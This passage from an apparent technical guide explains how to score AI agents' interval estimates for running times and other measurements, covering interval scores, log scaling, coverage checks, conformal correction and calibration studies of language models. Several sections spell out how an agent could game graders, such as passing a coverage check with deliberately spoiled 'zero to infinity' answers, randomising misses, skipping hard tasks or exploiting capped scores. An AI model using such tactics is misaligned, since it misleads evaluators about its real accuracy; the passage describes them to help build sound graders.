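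The extra intervals show more of the agent's belief, but they reduce the penalty for leaving out uncertainty. If A's agent had the same belief as B's, A's expected weighted score would be about 1.8 times B's, compared with 3.9 times under the 90% interval score. A single 90% interval therefore discourages unqualified point answers more strongly.

### Width, misses below and misses above

Since the score is a sum of three parts, a grader can average each part over many answers. If the question is about a cold start but an agent times the command with every file already in the cache, it will lose points mostly because reference values lie above its intervals. An overconfident but unbiased agent will lose about as much from values above its intervals as from values below them. If nearly all of the score comes from width, the agent is either working under noisy conditions or giving needlessly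 wide intervals, and the grader needs other evidence to tell which.

Papers use different names for the two penalties. When the reference value is below the interval, *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) calls the penalty overprediction, because the forecast was too high, whereas *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) calls it underprediction. It is clearer to say "misses below" when the reference value is below the interval and "misses above" when it is above.

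Bracher and colleagues plot the three parts as stacked bars for two models that forecast influenza in the United States during the 2016/2017 season. The models' 80% intervals had similar average widths, but one model's intervals contained 88% of the outcomes and the other's contained all of them. Although the first model's coverage was closer to the nominal 80%, its score was worse because its penalties were larger.

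Two sets of intervals can have the same coverage and similar average widths but different scores. Gneiting and Raftery showed this by simulating a series in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one. They compared three ways of making 95% intervals, with 100,000 forecasts each. The scores below are theirs, converted to the formula used here.

| How the interval was made | Coverage | Average width | Average score |
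|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the next value, given the current one | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| One fixed interval for every forecast | 95.08% | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Smallest average width for 95% overall coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.2 |

The intervals with the smallest average width looked best on coverage and width, but they shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest, and the interval score penalized them heavily when they missed there. An agent could do something similar by giving wide intervals for easy commands and point answers for very noisy ones. The interval score would penalize this, while a grader who looked only at average width and coverage might reward it.

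Allen and colleagues propose a different split, into

uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score from using the same interval for every case, with its ends at the 5% and 95% quantiles of all the outcomes. Discrimination is how much the agent's intervals could improve on that score after a statistical correction of their ends. Miscalibration is how much worse the uncorrected intervals score than the corrected ones. In a simulation by Allen and colleagues, the theoretical uncertainty is 5.83, and intervals with no miscalibration reduce it by 1.71, which gives an expected score of 4.13 (the figures are rounded). These components distinguish an agent whose intervals carry little information from one whose intervals are informative but miscalibrated. However, Allen and colleagues say that the method typically needs at least 500 answers. The fixed interval also means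 little if one question is about a 120 ms command and another about a ten-minute job.

### Skewed times and the shortest interval

A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes reporting it the uniquely best strategy. In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) examine which kinds of interval are elicitable. Equal-tailed intervals are, and many scoring rules work for them. For instance, a grader can apply any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to l, u and y before calculating the score, because this doesn't change which values are the quantiles.

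Under a few further conditions, the Winkler score is the only choice, up to rescaling and terms that don't depend on the report. The rule must be symmetric, so that misses of equal size above and below receive the same penalty. It must also either be translation invariant or scale with the measurements. Translation invariance means that adding 30 ms of start-up time to both ends and to the reference value leaves the score unchanged. Scaling means that multiplying all three by a constant multiplies the score by the same constant, and this option also requires the score to be a smooth enough function of the two ends. These conditions are reasonable for times in milliseconds, but a grader who cares about percentage errors might not want translation invariance.

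People often take a 90% interval to mean the shortest interval that contains 90% of the probability, rather than the equal-tailed one. The two are the same for a symmetric belief with a single peak, but running times are usually skewed. Suppose a command takes at least 100 ms, plus an exponentially distributed delay that averages 20 ms, so that longer delays are steadily rarer. For the next run, the equal-tailed 90% interval is 101 to 160 ms, and the shortest is 100 to 146 ms. The shortest interval is 13 ms narrower, but while the run never falls below it, the run exceeds it 10% of the time, often by a lot. Its expected interval score is 86 ms, compared with 79 ms for the equal-tailed interval. An agent that judges the distribution correctly and honestly reports its shortest interval therefore scores about 8% worse than if it had reported the equal-tailed one.

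Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no scoring rule can fix this in general, and they show why with an example from earlier work. A narrow belief puts 90% of the probability evenly over 100 to 101 ms and the remaining 10% over 102 to 105 ms, so its shortest 90% interval is 100 to 101 ms. A broader belief spreads the 90% over 100 to 102 ms instead, so its shortest 90% interval is 100 to 102 ms. A suitable rule would have to give the better expected score to "100 to 101" under the narrow belief and to "100 to 102" under the broad one.

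Suppose the agent is unsure which belief is right and gradually gives more weight to the broad one. The expected scores change steadily, so at some point the two answers must tie. But once the broad belief has any weight, "100 to 101" contains less than 90% of the probability, and "100 to 102" is the only correct answer. A tie would contradict this, so no such rule can exist. The proof covers many kinds of distribution, but Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a rule might exist for some smooth ones, including mixtures of bell curves.

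This matters most for questions about a single run. The error in a median of many runs is usually close to symmetric, even if the individual times are skewed, so the two intervals are nearly the same. They can still differ if the agent thinks the machine might be in a slow state that would shift the median upward.

Counts cause a separate problem, because several intervals can be equally good. In an example by Brehmer and Gneiting, adapted here to requests, a server completes 10, 11, 12 or 13 requests in a short window with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At a nominal level of 80%, the intervals "11 to 12" and "10 to 13" both have an expected score of 3, although the first contains the result 80% of the time and the second always contains it. A longer window reduces the problem because the possible rates are closer together.

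### Can anyone rank two intervals without knowing their quantiles?

Askanazi and colleagues object that interval forecasts are very hard to compare. In their setup, a researcher receives two long series of intervals and knows their nominal level, but not which quantiles the forecasters used. A 90% interval could run from the 5% to the 95% quantile, from the 1% to the 91%, or between many other pairs. Askanazi and colleagues want a rule that scores the shortest correctly calibrated interval best and that the researcher can apply without knowing the true distribution or the chosen quantiles. None of the popular rules they examine meets both conditions in general.

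Askanazi and colleagues show that the interval score can favour a wider interval with worse coverage. Their example uses a skewed distribution between 0 and 1 and a nominal level of 75%. The shortest interval with exactly 75% coverage is 0.13 wide and has an expected score of 0.29. Another interval is 0.19 wide and covers only 70%, but it has a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.26. Its ends are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles, which minimise the expected score. Askanazi and colleagues point out that the forecaster and the researcher had different targets. They suggest asking for complete probability distributions, for which good scoring rules exist.

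The example is a good reason not to apply the interval score to intervals made for some other purpose. But Askanazi and colleagues accept that such scores are reasonable when the quantiles are known, and someone who tests an agent can specify the quantiles. The question could ask for two values, with a 5% chance that the grader's median falls below the lower one and a 5% chance that it falls above the upper one. Brehmer and Gneiting also recommend equal-tailed intervals, partly because there is no suitable scoring rule for the shortest interval.

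Specifying the quantiles answers only part of the objection, because two quantiles carry less information than a full distribution and can't show, for example, that it has two peaks. Askanazi and colleagues also leave open how to compare intervals for quantities on different scales. The interval score has the same unit as the quantity, so averaging B's score of 18 ms with the score for a memory question would mean adding milliseconds to megabytes.

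## How can milliseconds, gigabytes and requests per second be scored on one scale?

An interval score has a unit, so the choice of unit can determine an average. Suppose the earlier agent that mistook the heap for peak memory reported 309.5 to 310.5 MB when the true peak was 480 MB. Its score is 3,391 in megabytes but 3.391 in gigabytes. Averaged with B's score of 18 on the timing question, the memory mistake dominates in megabytes and hardly counts in gigabytes.

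The score grows in proportion to the values, so using one unit throughout doesn't solve the problem. If the reference value falls outside the interval by 10%, the penalty is 20 ms on a 10 ms task and 20 seconds on a 10-second task, a thousand times more.

In a hypothetical test, nine tasks take 10 ms each and one takes 10 s. A careless agent answers "5 ms" for each short task and "9.75 to 10.25 s" for the long one. A careful agent answers "9.75 to 10.25 ms" for each short task and "9.25 to 10.75 s" for the long one. The careless agent gets the lower, and therefore better, average score, 140 ms against 150 ms, even though its answers were half the true value on all nine short tasks.

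Epidemiologists have the same problem with forecasts for large and small countries. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, studied forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. For cases two weeks ahead, their fitted curve implies that a forecast ten times as large scored about 7.5 times as high. After they took logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, the scores hardly depended on size.

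### Taking logarithms first

The logarithmic interval score applies the usual formula to the logarithms of both ends and of the reference value:

ln(u/l)

plus (2/α) × ln(l/y) if y is below l

plus (2/α) × ln(y/u) if y is above u

The best report still runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile. The running answers now score as follows.

| Answer | Width, ln(u/l) | Penalty | Logarithmic score | Original score |
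|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "121 ms" | 0 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 20 ms |
| B, "112 to 130 ms" | 0.149 | 0 | 0.149 | 18 ms |
| C, "20 to 700 ms" | 3.56 | 0 | 3.56 | 680 ms |
| D, "100 to 104 ms" | 0.039 | 2.862 | 2.90 | 324 ms |

The order is the same, but D is now much closer to C. Small differences in logarithms are roughly percentage differences, so B's 0.149 means a width of about 15%. Bosse and colleagues show that the error in logarithms stays close to the error divided by the average of forecast and outcome, even when one is two or three times the other.

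On this scale, the careless agent's average is 12.5 and the careful agent's is 0.06.

Logarithms also give equivalent time and rate intervals the same score. If a server handles requests one after another and an agent reports 10 to 12 ms per request, the equivalent rate is 83.3 to 100 requests per second. On a log scale, both intervals have a width of ln(1.2), or 0.182. If the reference is 12.6 ms, or 79.4 requests per second, both intervals miss it by ln(1.05) and score 1.16. Without logarithms, the scores would be 14 ms and 96 requests per second, which can't be meaningfully compared.

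Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, score language models in powers of ten. Their questions ask for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, where the answer is 13, meaning 10¹³ pennies. Three small commercial models averaged 28 to 31 with nominal 90% intervals. A point answer would score 28 if it were wrong by 1.4 powers of ten, or a factor of 25. These scores use base-10 logarithms, so they must be multiplied by 2.3 to be comparable with the table above.

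### Zeros, differences and coarse timers

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the interval "0 to 5 MB" has infinite width on a logarithmic scale. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) recommends the logarithmic rule for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude, and the ordinary rule for quantities of similar size.

Differences can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. For example, an estimate of how many milliseconds a setting saves may be "−2 to 3 ms". The grader can instead ask for the ratio of the new time to the old one, which is always positive.

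A coarse clock can distort the scores of short tasks even when it doesn't round their times to zero. If the grader's clock records a 4 ms task as 10 ms, the accurate answer "3 to 5 ms" scores 14.4, and if it records 0, the score is infinite. The grader should time a few hundred repetitions together and divide by the number of repetitions.

Another remedy is to add a small constant a to every value before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues say this makes little difference to values above 5a and almost none above 50a. A very large a restores the original weighting, while a very small one can give tiny quantities the most weight, as it did for the smallest locations in their data with a = 0.001. The constant also gives equivalent time and rate intervals different widths on the log scale. With a = 1, "10 to 12 ms" has a width of 0.167 and "83.3 to 100 per second" has a width of 0.180.

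Even for large positive values, a percentage can be the wrong measure. If a fixed one-second wait is added to the command, B's interval becomes "1,112 to 1,130 ms" and its score drops from 0.149 to 0.016, although the agent has no more information than before.

Counts are also hard to score because their relative spread depends on their size. If requests finish at random moments, a count of 12 typically varies by about 29% and a count of 1,200 by about 3%, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would expect a logarithmic score ten times worse on the small count. Taking square roots gives random counts nearly the same spread, but it makes the score depend on units again.

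### Dividing by a fixed amount or by the outcome

A grader who doesn't want to use logarithms can divide the ordinary interval score by a constant instead. If the constant given in the question is 10 ms, B scores 1.8 and D scores 32.4. Brehmer and Gneiting note that scaling a score by a positive constant doesn't change which report has the best expected score, so the rule stays proper.

The constant must not depend on anything the agent is unsure about, so a published unit is suitable. A secret measurement of the same command from last month would be fixed in advance, but it would tend to be high when the new reference value is high. Dividing by it would therefore be much like dividing by the outcome, from the agent's point of view.

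Dividing by the reference value itself turns every error into a percentage of the true value, but it also shrinks the penalty for errors when the outcome is large, so the agent can improve its score by reporting an interval that is too low. Raising the upper end by 1 ms adds 1/y to the penalty whatever the outcome y, and removes 20/y if y is above the interval. The best upper end is therefore the point where the outcomes above it hold 5% of the total weight, where each outcome's weight is its probability divided by its size. Large outcomes have small weights, so more than 5% of the probability ends up above the interval.

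Gneiting (2009) proves in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that if a grader multiplies a score by a function w(y) of the outcome, the best report for a belief with density f(y) is the one that would be right for a belief with density proportional to w(y) × f(y).

Suppose an agent is very unsure how long our command takes, and its belief about the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve centred on ln(120) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 90% interval that matches this belief is 53 to 273 ms. If the grader divides by the outcome, the agent gets its best expected score by reporting 41 to 213 ms, even though it believes this interval has only an 86% chance of containing the reference value. For an agent as well informed as B's, both ends would move by only 0.2%, so the distortion matters mainly for hard questions.

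Percentage error can strongly favor low point answers. Gneiting simulated 100,000 values of a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who knew the true average for each day with a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was about 18 times smaller.

Dividing by the midpoint of the agent's own interval is even worse, because the agent can increase the divisor. The unsure agent would expect a score of 1.84 for its honest interval but a better score, 1.63, for "53 to 400 ms". Any interval that starts at zero and contains the reference value scores 2, so "zero to a year" would score better than D, which scores 3.2.

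### Turning the score into a mark

Benchmarks usually report marks between 0 and 1, where higher is better, but the interval score has no upper limit. Subtracting the score from a constant, or multiplying it by a positive constant, doesn't change which report is best. A grader could define the mark as 1 minus the logarithmic score. A would get 0.83 and B 0.85, but C would get −2.56 and D −1.90.

Replacing negative marks with zero caps the loss at 1, so errors past that point add no further penalty. The table shows the effect on the unsure agent.

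| Report | Chance it contains the reference | Expected score without a cap | Average mark with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "53 to 273 ms" (honest) | 90% | 2.06 | 0 |
| "96 to 151 ms" | 35% | 4.70 | 0.20 |
| "120 ms" | point answer | 7.98 | 0.04 |

The honest interval is so wide that it scores zero even when it contains the reference value. The narrow interval usually misses the reference value, but it scores 0.55 when it contains it and no worse than the honest interval when it doesn't. Without the cap, reporting the narrow interval instead would more than double the expected loss.

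Raising the cap to 4 reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. With marks of 1 − score/4, the honest interval averages 0.54, while "65 to 222 ms", which has a 78% chance of containing the reference, averages 0.57. For an agent with B's belief, even a cap of 1 makes little difference, since the best report still has 89% coverage. *LLM eBay* (2026), a proposal for a marketplace in fine-tuned language models, puts a floor under sellers' scores and similarly derives that the distortion is negligible when truthful reports rarely reach the floor. A grader of measurements can't rely on this, because honest reports reach the cap on the most uncertain questions.

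The grader can bound the score without rewarding gambles by limiting the values instead of the loss. The grader announces a range, say 10 ms to 10 s, and moves any interval endpoint or reference value outside it to the nearest limit before scoring. Brehmer and Gneiting's general formula allows this because it needs only a function that never decreases. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves the equivalent for yes-or-no forecasts, where limiting the stated probability to a fixed range keeps a rule proper but not strictly proper. An honest report still gets the best expected score, but others may tie with it because reports beyond the same limit are scored identically.

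The worst possible logarithmic score is then 20 × ln(1,000), or 138, and dividing by 138 gives marks between 0 and 1. These marks bunch together at the top, with B getting 0.999, D 0.979 and C 0.974. A bounded mark that spreads out ordinary answers has to flatten the large losses, which rewards gambling.

Greenberg built an app that trains people to judge their own uncertainty. It limits the score on each interval question to between +10 and about −57 points, because one terrible answer could otherwise ruin a learner's total. Greenberg acknowledges that the resulting interval rules aren't proper.

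Outliers are a reasonable worry for agents too. An agent that writes "s" instead of "ms" is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and scores about 138 on the logarithmic scale. In a set of 100 questions, that slip adds 1.4 to the average, while an honest answer like B's has an expected score of 0.19. It still seems better to keep the uncapped average and publish the number of such slips beside it than to cap every answer.

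### Averaging over tasks

Logarithms remove the effect of a measurement's size on the score, but not the effect of a question's difficulty. The unsure agent's honest answer has an expected score of 2.06, more than ten times the score of an answer like B's. An equal-weight average therefore still depends heavily on the noisiest questions. The grader may want this, because agents differ most on those questions in how well they handle uncertainty. If not, the grader can give those questions less weight, as long as it sets the weights beforehand and doesn't base them on the reference values.

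Weighting every question equally can also be unfair. With 30 timing questions and 3 memory questions, an agent that always reads the wrong memory figure loses points on only 9% of the questions. Averaging scores within each kind of question and then across kinds would give memory as much influence as timing.

Bracher and colleagues consider it desirable for large values to dominate epidemic scores, because this focuses attention on the places and weeks with the most cases. The equivalent for performance would be total machine time, which depends on both how often a program runs and how long it takes. A 10 ms request that a server handles a million times a day uses 10,000 seconds, while a 10-second job that runs once uses 10. Someone planning capacity should therefore weight the request a thousand times more heavily than the job, but the raw scores give more weight to the job.

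The choice of scale can change which model scores best. When Bosse and colleagues compared seven forecasting models on both scales, the models' ranks for a single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their average results shifted considerably. One model that often forecast too many cases did better on the logarithmic scale, where overshooting is penalized less. The combined forecast of all the teams ranked first on both scales.

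Performance benchmarks often average speedups with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. Using it for interval scores is a mistake because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the *scores*, which is different from scoring the logarithms of the values and isn't proper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, overconfident models did best when the researchers took logarithms after scoring. One point answer that exactly matched the reference value would also score zero and give the agent a perfect geometric mean of zero, however bad its other answers were.

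Agents may also answer different subsets of the questions. Bosse and colleagues handle missing forecasts by comparing models in pairs, using only the cases that both answered. They divide one model's average score by the other's and take the geometric mean of each model's ratios. They note that ratios of averages are also technically improper, though researchers generally consider them unproblematic. But an agent could still skip the questions it expects to do badly on, so an abstention like E's needs its own penalty.

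## What can a coverage check detect, and what does it miss?

A coverage check tests whether about 90% of an agent's 90% intervals contain their reference values. In the running example, B and C are hits and D is a miss. A is also a miss, as nearly every point answer would be, and E doesn't count.

An honest agent should miss 10% of the time, so D's miss alone is no evidence of overconfidence. The check needs many tasks.

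### How many tasks are enough?

If the intervals are honest and the tasks are independent, the number of hits in n tasks follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The standard error of the observed coverage, which is its typical distance from 90%, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

Suppose the grader fails any agent with so few hits that an honest agent would do as badly at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often this rule catches agents whose real coverage is 75% or 85%.

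| Tasks | Standard error | Fails at | Honest agent fails | 75% agent fails | 85% agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 15 hits or fewer | 4.3% | 59% | 17% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 40 hits or fewer | 2.5% | 84% | 21% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 172 hits or fewer | 4.3% | over 99.9% | 68% |

With 20 tasks, an agent whose intervals miss two and a half times as often as they should still passes the coverage check 41% of the time. For 90% intervals, 18 hits in 20 looks perfect, but the 95% confidence interval for the agent's real coverage is 68% to 99%.

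Intervals that are too wide are even harder to detect. An honest agent gets 20 hits out of 20 about 12% of the time, so 20 tasks can't expose an agent that answers like C every time. The grader needs at least 29 tasks before a perfect record becomes suspicious at the 5% level. Even then, an honest agent can have a perfect record. If a program's peak memory is the same on every run, the agent can report the exact figure and always be right. Epstein and colleagues prove that the best-scoring 90% interval contains at least 90% of the probability in the agent's belief, and that it is guaranteed to contain exactly 90% only when the distribution is continuous.

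These calculations also assume exact reference values. If the grader's reference is as noisy as the agent's estimate, honest intervals contain the reference value 75.5% of the time, and an honest agent would fail the 50-task check about four times in five.

### Tasks that fail together

The binomial distribution assumes that a miss on one task doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. That assumption rarely holds for 50 tasks run on one machine in one afternoon. If the machine is hot, every command may run a few percent slower than it did when the grader measured it, and many intervals will miss on the same side.

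If r is the correlation between hits on two tasks in the same session, the standard error for n tasks in one session becomes

√(0.09/n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose half the variance of each error comes from a shift that all tasks in the session share. The agent allows for this, so each interval still has a 90% chance of containing its reference. With normally distributed errors, r is about 0.16, and the standard error for 50 tasks is 12.6 points instead of 4.2. An honest agent would fail the 50-task check about 15% of the time instead of 2.5%. Adding tasks to the same session would hardly help, because the standard error never falls below 12 points.

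Ten sessions of five tasks would reduce the standard error to 5.4 points. The grader can also estimate the standard error without knowing r, by drawing whole sessions at random with replacement, recalculating the coverage, and repeating this many times. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a study of methods for judging how certain an agent is, resamples whole tasks 1,000 times. The intervals for its leading methods typically overlap, which leaves most of the rankings unresolved. For a coverage check, it is better to draw sessions than tasks, because tasks in the same session can fail together.

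### Full marks without a measurement

An agent can pass a 90% coverage check without running any commands. If it answers "zero to infinity" on nine tasks and "zero to zero" on the tenth, its coverage is exactly 90%.

This trick works for any number of tasks. A grader might notice if the agent got exactly 180 hits in 200, which an honest agent does only 9% of the time, but the agent can vary the total by deciding at random whether to spoil each answer. It can also make its misses as wide as its hits, for instance by answering "more than a year" for a command that takes 120 ms.

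Subtler ways of gaming a coverage check are harder to detect. An agent that learns its results as it goes can make up for early misses by giving very wide intervals later. An agent can also decline the tasks it finds difficult, since coverage counts only the intervals it gives.

Unlike the interval score, coverage also doesn't reflect the size of a miss. If D had reported "100 to 119.9 ms", it would have missed by 0.1 ms, and the check would have counted that the same as a 16 ms miss.

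### Right on average, wrong on the hard tasks

Even without gaming, an agent can achieve the correct overall coverage with intervals that are too wide on some tasks and too narrow on others. Suppose half the tasks are quiet, with a typical error of 1%, and half are noisy, with a typical error of 5%. Correct 90% intervals would be ±1.6% on the quiet tasks and ±8.2% on the noisy ones. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart might use ±6.4% for every task. Its intervals would then contain the reference value on almost all the quiet tasks and 80% of the noisy ones, which averages to about 90%.

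The overall check would pass this agent, but a separate check on 100 noisy tasks would catch it 87% of the time. The grader has to define the groups before seeing the results, perhaps from the spread of earlier runs, and shouldn't use too many. If it tests ten independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest agent will fail at least one 40% of the time.

### FermiEval

FermiEval is the benchmark of rough estimation questions that Epstein and colleagues scored in powers of ten. The questions come from Science Olympiad, an American school competition, with 500 for training the corrections and 500 for testing. The prompt asks for an interval from 10^L to 10^U at a nominal confidence level, where L and U are whole numbers that can be equal if the model's confidence in a single power is high enough. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok,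 and the nominal levels were 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%.

On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Coverage hardly rose when the prompt specified a higher confidence level. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with interval scores in powers of ten.

| Nominal level | Coverage, model's own intervals | Coverage, from token probabilities | Score, own intervals | Score, from token probabilities | Score, after conformal correction |
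|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

With 500 questions, the standard error of each coverage figure is about two percentage points, so the small dip at 95% could be due to chance. The gap between 64% and 99% is far too large for chance to explain.

For the token-probability columns, Epstein and colleagues built the intervals differently. They used the probability GPT-4o-mini assigns to each possible first token of its answer, collecting the most probable whole numbers until their total probability exceeded the nominal level. At the 90% level, this raised coverage from 63% to 85% but made the score worse, so a grader who looked only at coverage would have seen a clear improvement.

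Epstein and colleagues propose that coverage is flat because a model has access to only a slice of its belief on each query and reports an interval for that slice as if it were the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the belief, a 90% interval for the slice contains 0.9 × 65%, or 59%, of the whole, and a 99% interval contains 64%, which are both close to the observed values. If the position of the slice varies at random, asking the same question many times and combining the extreme ends would recover the full interval. This is a hypothesis, and there are simpler explanations. For example, a model might give intervals of nearly the same width whatever confidence level is requested.

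### The conformal correction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* is a way of adjusting intervals using past errors. Epstein and colleagues apply it as follows.

1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, calculate s, the larger of L − y and y − U, where y is the answer. If the interval missed, s is the distance by which it missed. If the interval contained the answer, s is zero or negative and shows how much room there was.
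3. Sort the values of s from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Lower the bottom of every new interval by q and raise the top by q.

For 500 questions and a 90% interval, k is 451. A 90% interval needs at least nine questions and a 99% interval at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

The s of a new question from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps, as with the prediction interval from 40 sorted runs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, however bad the original intervals were.

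After the correction, the intervals in FermiEval had close to their nominal coverage at every level. The average score of the three models improved by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

The correction can't identify which intervals are wrong. Suppose a grader applies it to the logarithms of running times, and q corresponds to a factor of 1.09. B's interval becomes 103 to 142 ms, which is wider than it needed to be. D's becomes 92 to 113 ms and still misses. The correction guarantees coverage only over all tasks together, so quiet tasks can still be over-covered and noisy ones under-covered. The guarantee also depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones, so it doesn't hold for a busy cloud server if the past errors came from an idle desktop computer.

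*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that stretches each interval in proportion to its width, so one correction can serve quantities of very different sizes. It brought coverage close to the nominal 95% in most of the paper's groups. For performance measurements, it would not change answers like A, because an interval of zero width stays at zero however much it is stretched.

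Intervals with better coverage are usually wider. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) compares conformal methods for putting intervals around the marks language models give to texts they judge. The basic method, which uses the same s as Epstein and colleagues, had coverage at or near 90% almost everywhere, but its intervals were among the widest. Some alternatives gave narrower intervals, but their coverage often fell below 85%.

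A grader should be careful about correcting intervals before scoring them. The correction helps people who use the answers, but it also credits an overconfident agent with coverage that its own intervals didn't achieve.

### Too sure of narrow ranges, too unsure of wide ones

FermiEval fixes the probability and lets the model choose the width of the interval. LifeEval, a test introduced in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), fixes the width and asks for the probability. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and guesses the age at which they will die. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from American life tables, so their results are free of the random variation that affects a count of hits.

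The 11 models were far too confident about narrow ranges and not confident enough about wide ones. Their stated confidence averaged 34.2% for the 1-year radius, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year radius, where the actual probability was 92.0%.

This qualifies the usual conclusion that language models are overconfident. In both studies, the models adjusted too little. In FermiEval, coverage barely rose when the models were prompted for more certainty, and in LifeEval, stated confidence moved by 46 points while the actual probability moved by 82. Psychologists have long called this the *hard-easy effect* in people. If it also applies to timings, an agent might be too confident that its median is within 1% of the reference value and not confident enough that it is within 50%, and a test at a single level would find only one of these errors.

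Models marketed as reasoning models stated 53.5% on average over all the LifeEval questions and achieved 54.2%, while ordinary chat models stated 66.5% and achieved 52.8%. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training. A model acting as judge found strong evidence of this in 22% of the answers, and in over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers with no such evidence.

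If an agent gives a prediction interval for the next running time, the grader can make 200 runs and calculate the share that fall inside it. This estimates the interval's actual coverage probability from a single task, instead of recording one hit or miss. The 200 runs should come from several sessions.

### Newer models and computed intervals

FermiEval tested small models that are now old, and they answered from memory. Studies of newer models have found the same problem, though its size varies widely.

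*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a news search tool and 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. No model reached 90% coverage. The results ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the models in FermiEval, the three models tested at several confidence levels without the search tool widened their intervals when asked for more certainty, but not by enough.

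Asking for a specific level also raised coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68.2% when it didn't specify a level. A question about running time should therefore state the level.

Coverage also depended on the question. It was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was over 100,000. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five, probably because models search longer on harder questions. An agent that repeats a benchmark many times may likewise do so because the timings keep varying, so it could be useful to group tasks by number of runs.

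Hobor and colleagues found much worse coverage, between 9% and 44%, when they asked eleven models for 400 statistics with 95% intervals. One such statistic was the share of people in a country with a certain personality trait. More reasoning effort widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage. Part of the shortfall may come from the wording. In one prompt, they asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which a model could interpret as the tiny sampling error of a large survey instead of its own uncertainty about the figure.

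*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) provides the closest evidence to measurement. Agents receive a story and a table of artificial data, and write code to estimate a quantity such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. On many tasks, noisy measurements replace some of the important columns. The agents can run any analysis, so their intervals come from calculations on data instead of from memory. The twelve models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

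Only 39% of 2,231 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. Coverage was 56% on an exam designed to resemble real data and 37% on a harder exam. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true value but was too narrow to include it. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on the yes-or-no parts of both exams, but ranked fourth overall on the harder exam because its intervals were weaker than its point estimates.

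An interval calculated from data can leave out most of the uncertainty. On one task, the true effect was 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three attempts. The data didn't determine which statistical adjustment to use, and agents chose a new one on each attempt. An interval based on the scatter of the data under one adjustment can't include the differences between adjustments. On another task, every model got the same value on every attempt, and it was too small, so agreement between attempts was misleading. Code alignment and cached files can produce similar errors in timings.

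No published study seems to have examined the intervals that agents give for running times, throughput or memory they have measured themselves. The results from *CausalDS* may not apply to these measurements, since timing a command is much simpler than estimating a causal effect from corrupted data.

However, intervals for simple measurements can also have very low coverage. In the earlier example, times scatter by 10 ms between single runs and shift by 5 ms between sessions. If an agent makes 40 runs in one session and correctly calculates a textbook 90% interval for the median, about 3.3 ms either side, that interval has only a 46% chance of containing the machine's usual median.

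## How should wide intervals be penalised?

A coverage check counts "20 to 700 ms" as a hit, so a grader who wants useful answers has to penalise width too. The interval score does this by adding the width to the penalty for a miss. Under several other, simpler-looking rules, an agent can score better by reporting something other than its real 90% interval.

### Dividing the error by the stated uncertainty

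Measurement laboratories have long had to grade answers that come with an uncertainty. In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value, which serves as the reference value. Calibration laboratories often use the E_n number:

E_n = (result − assigned value) / √(U² + U_ref²)

U is the laboratory's expanded uncertainty and U_ref is the expanded uncertainty of the assigned value. According to Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, the two combined correspond to a confidence interval of about 95%. A result passes if E_n lies between −1 and 1.

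To apply this to the running answers, we can take each interval's midpoint as the result and its half-width as U, and assume an uncertainty of 2 ms for the reference.

| Answer | Error of midpoint | Half-width | E_n, ignoring the sign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "121 ms" | 1 ms | 0 | 0.50 | passes |
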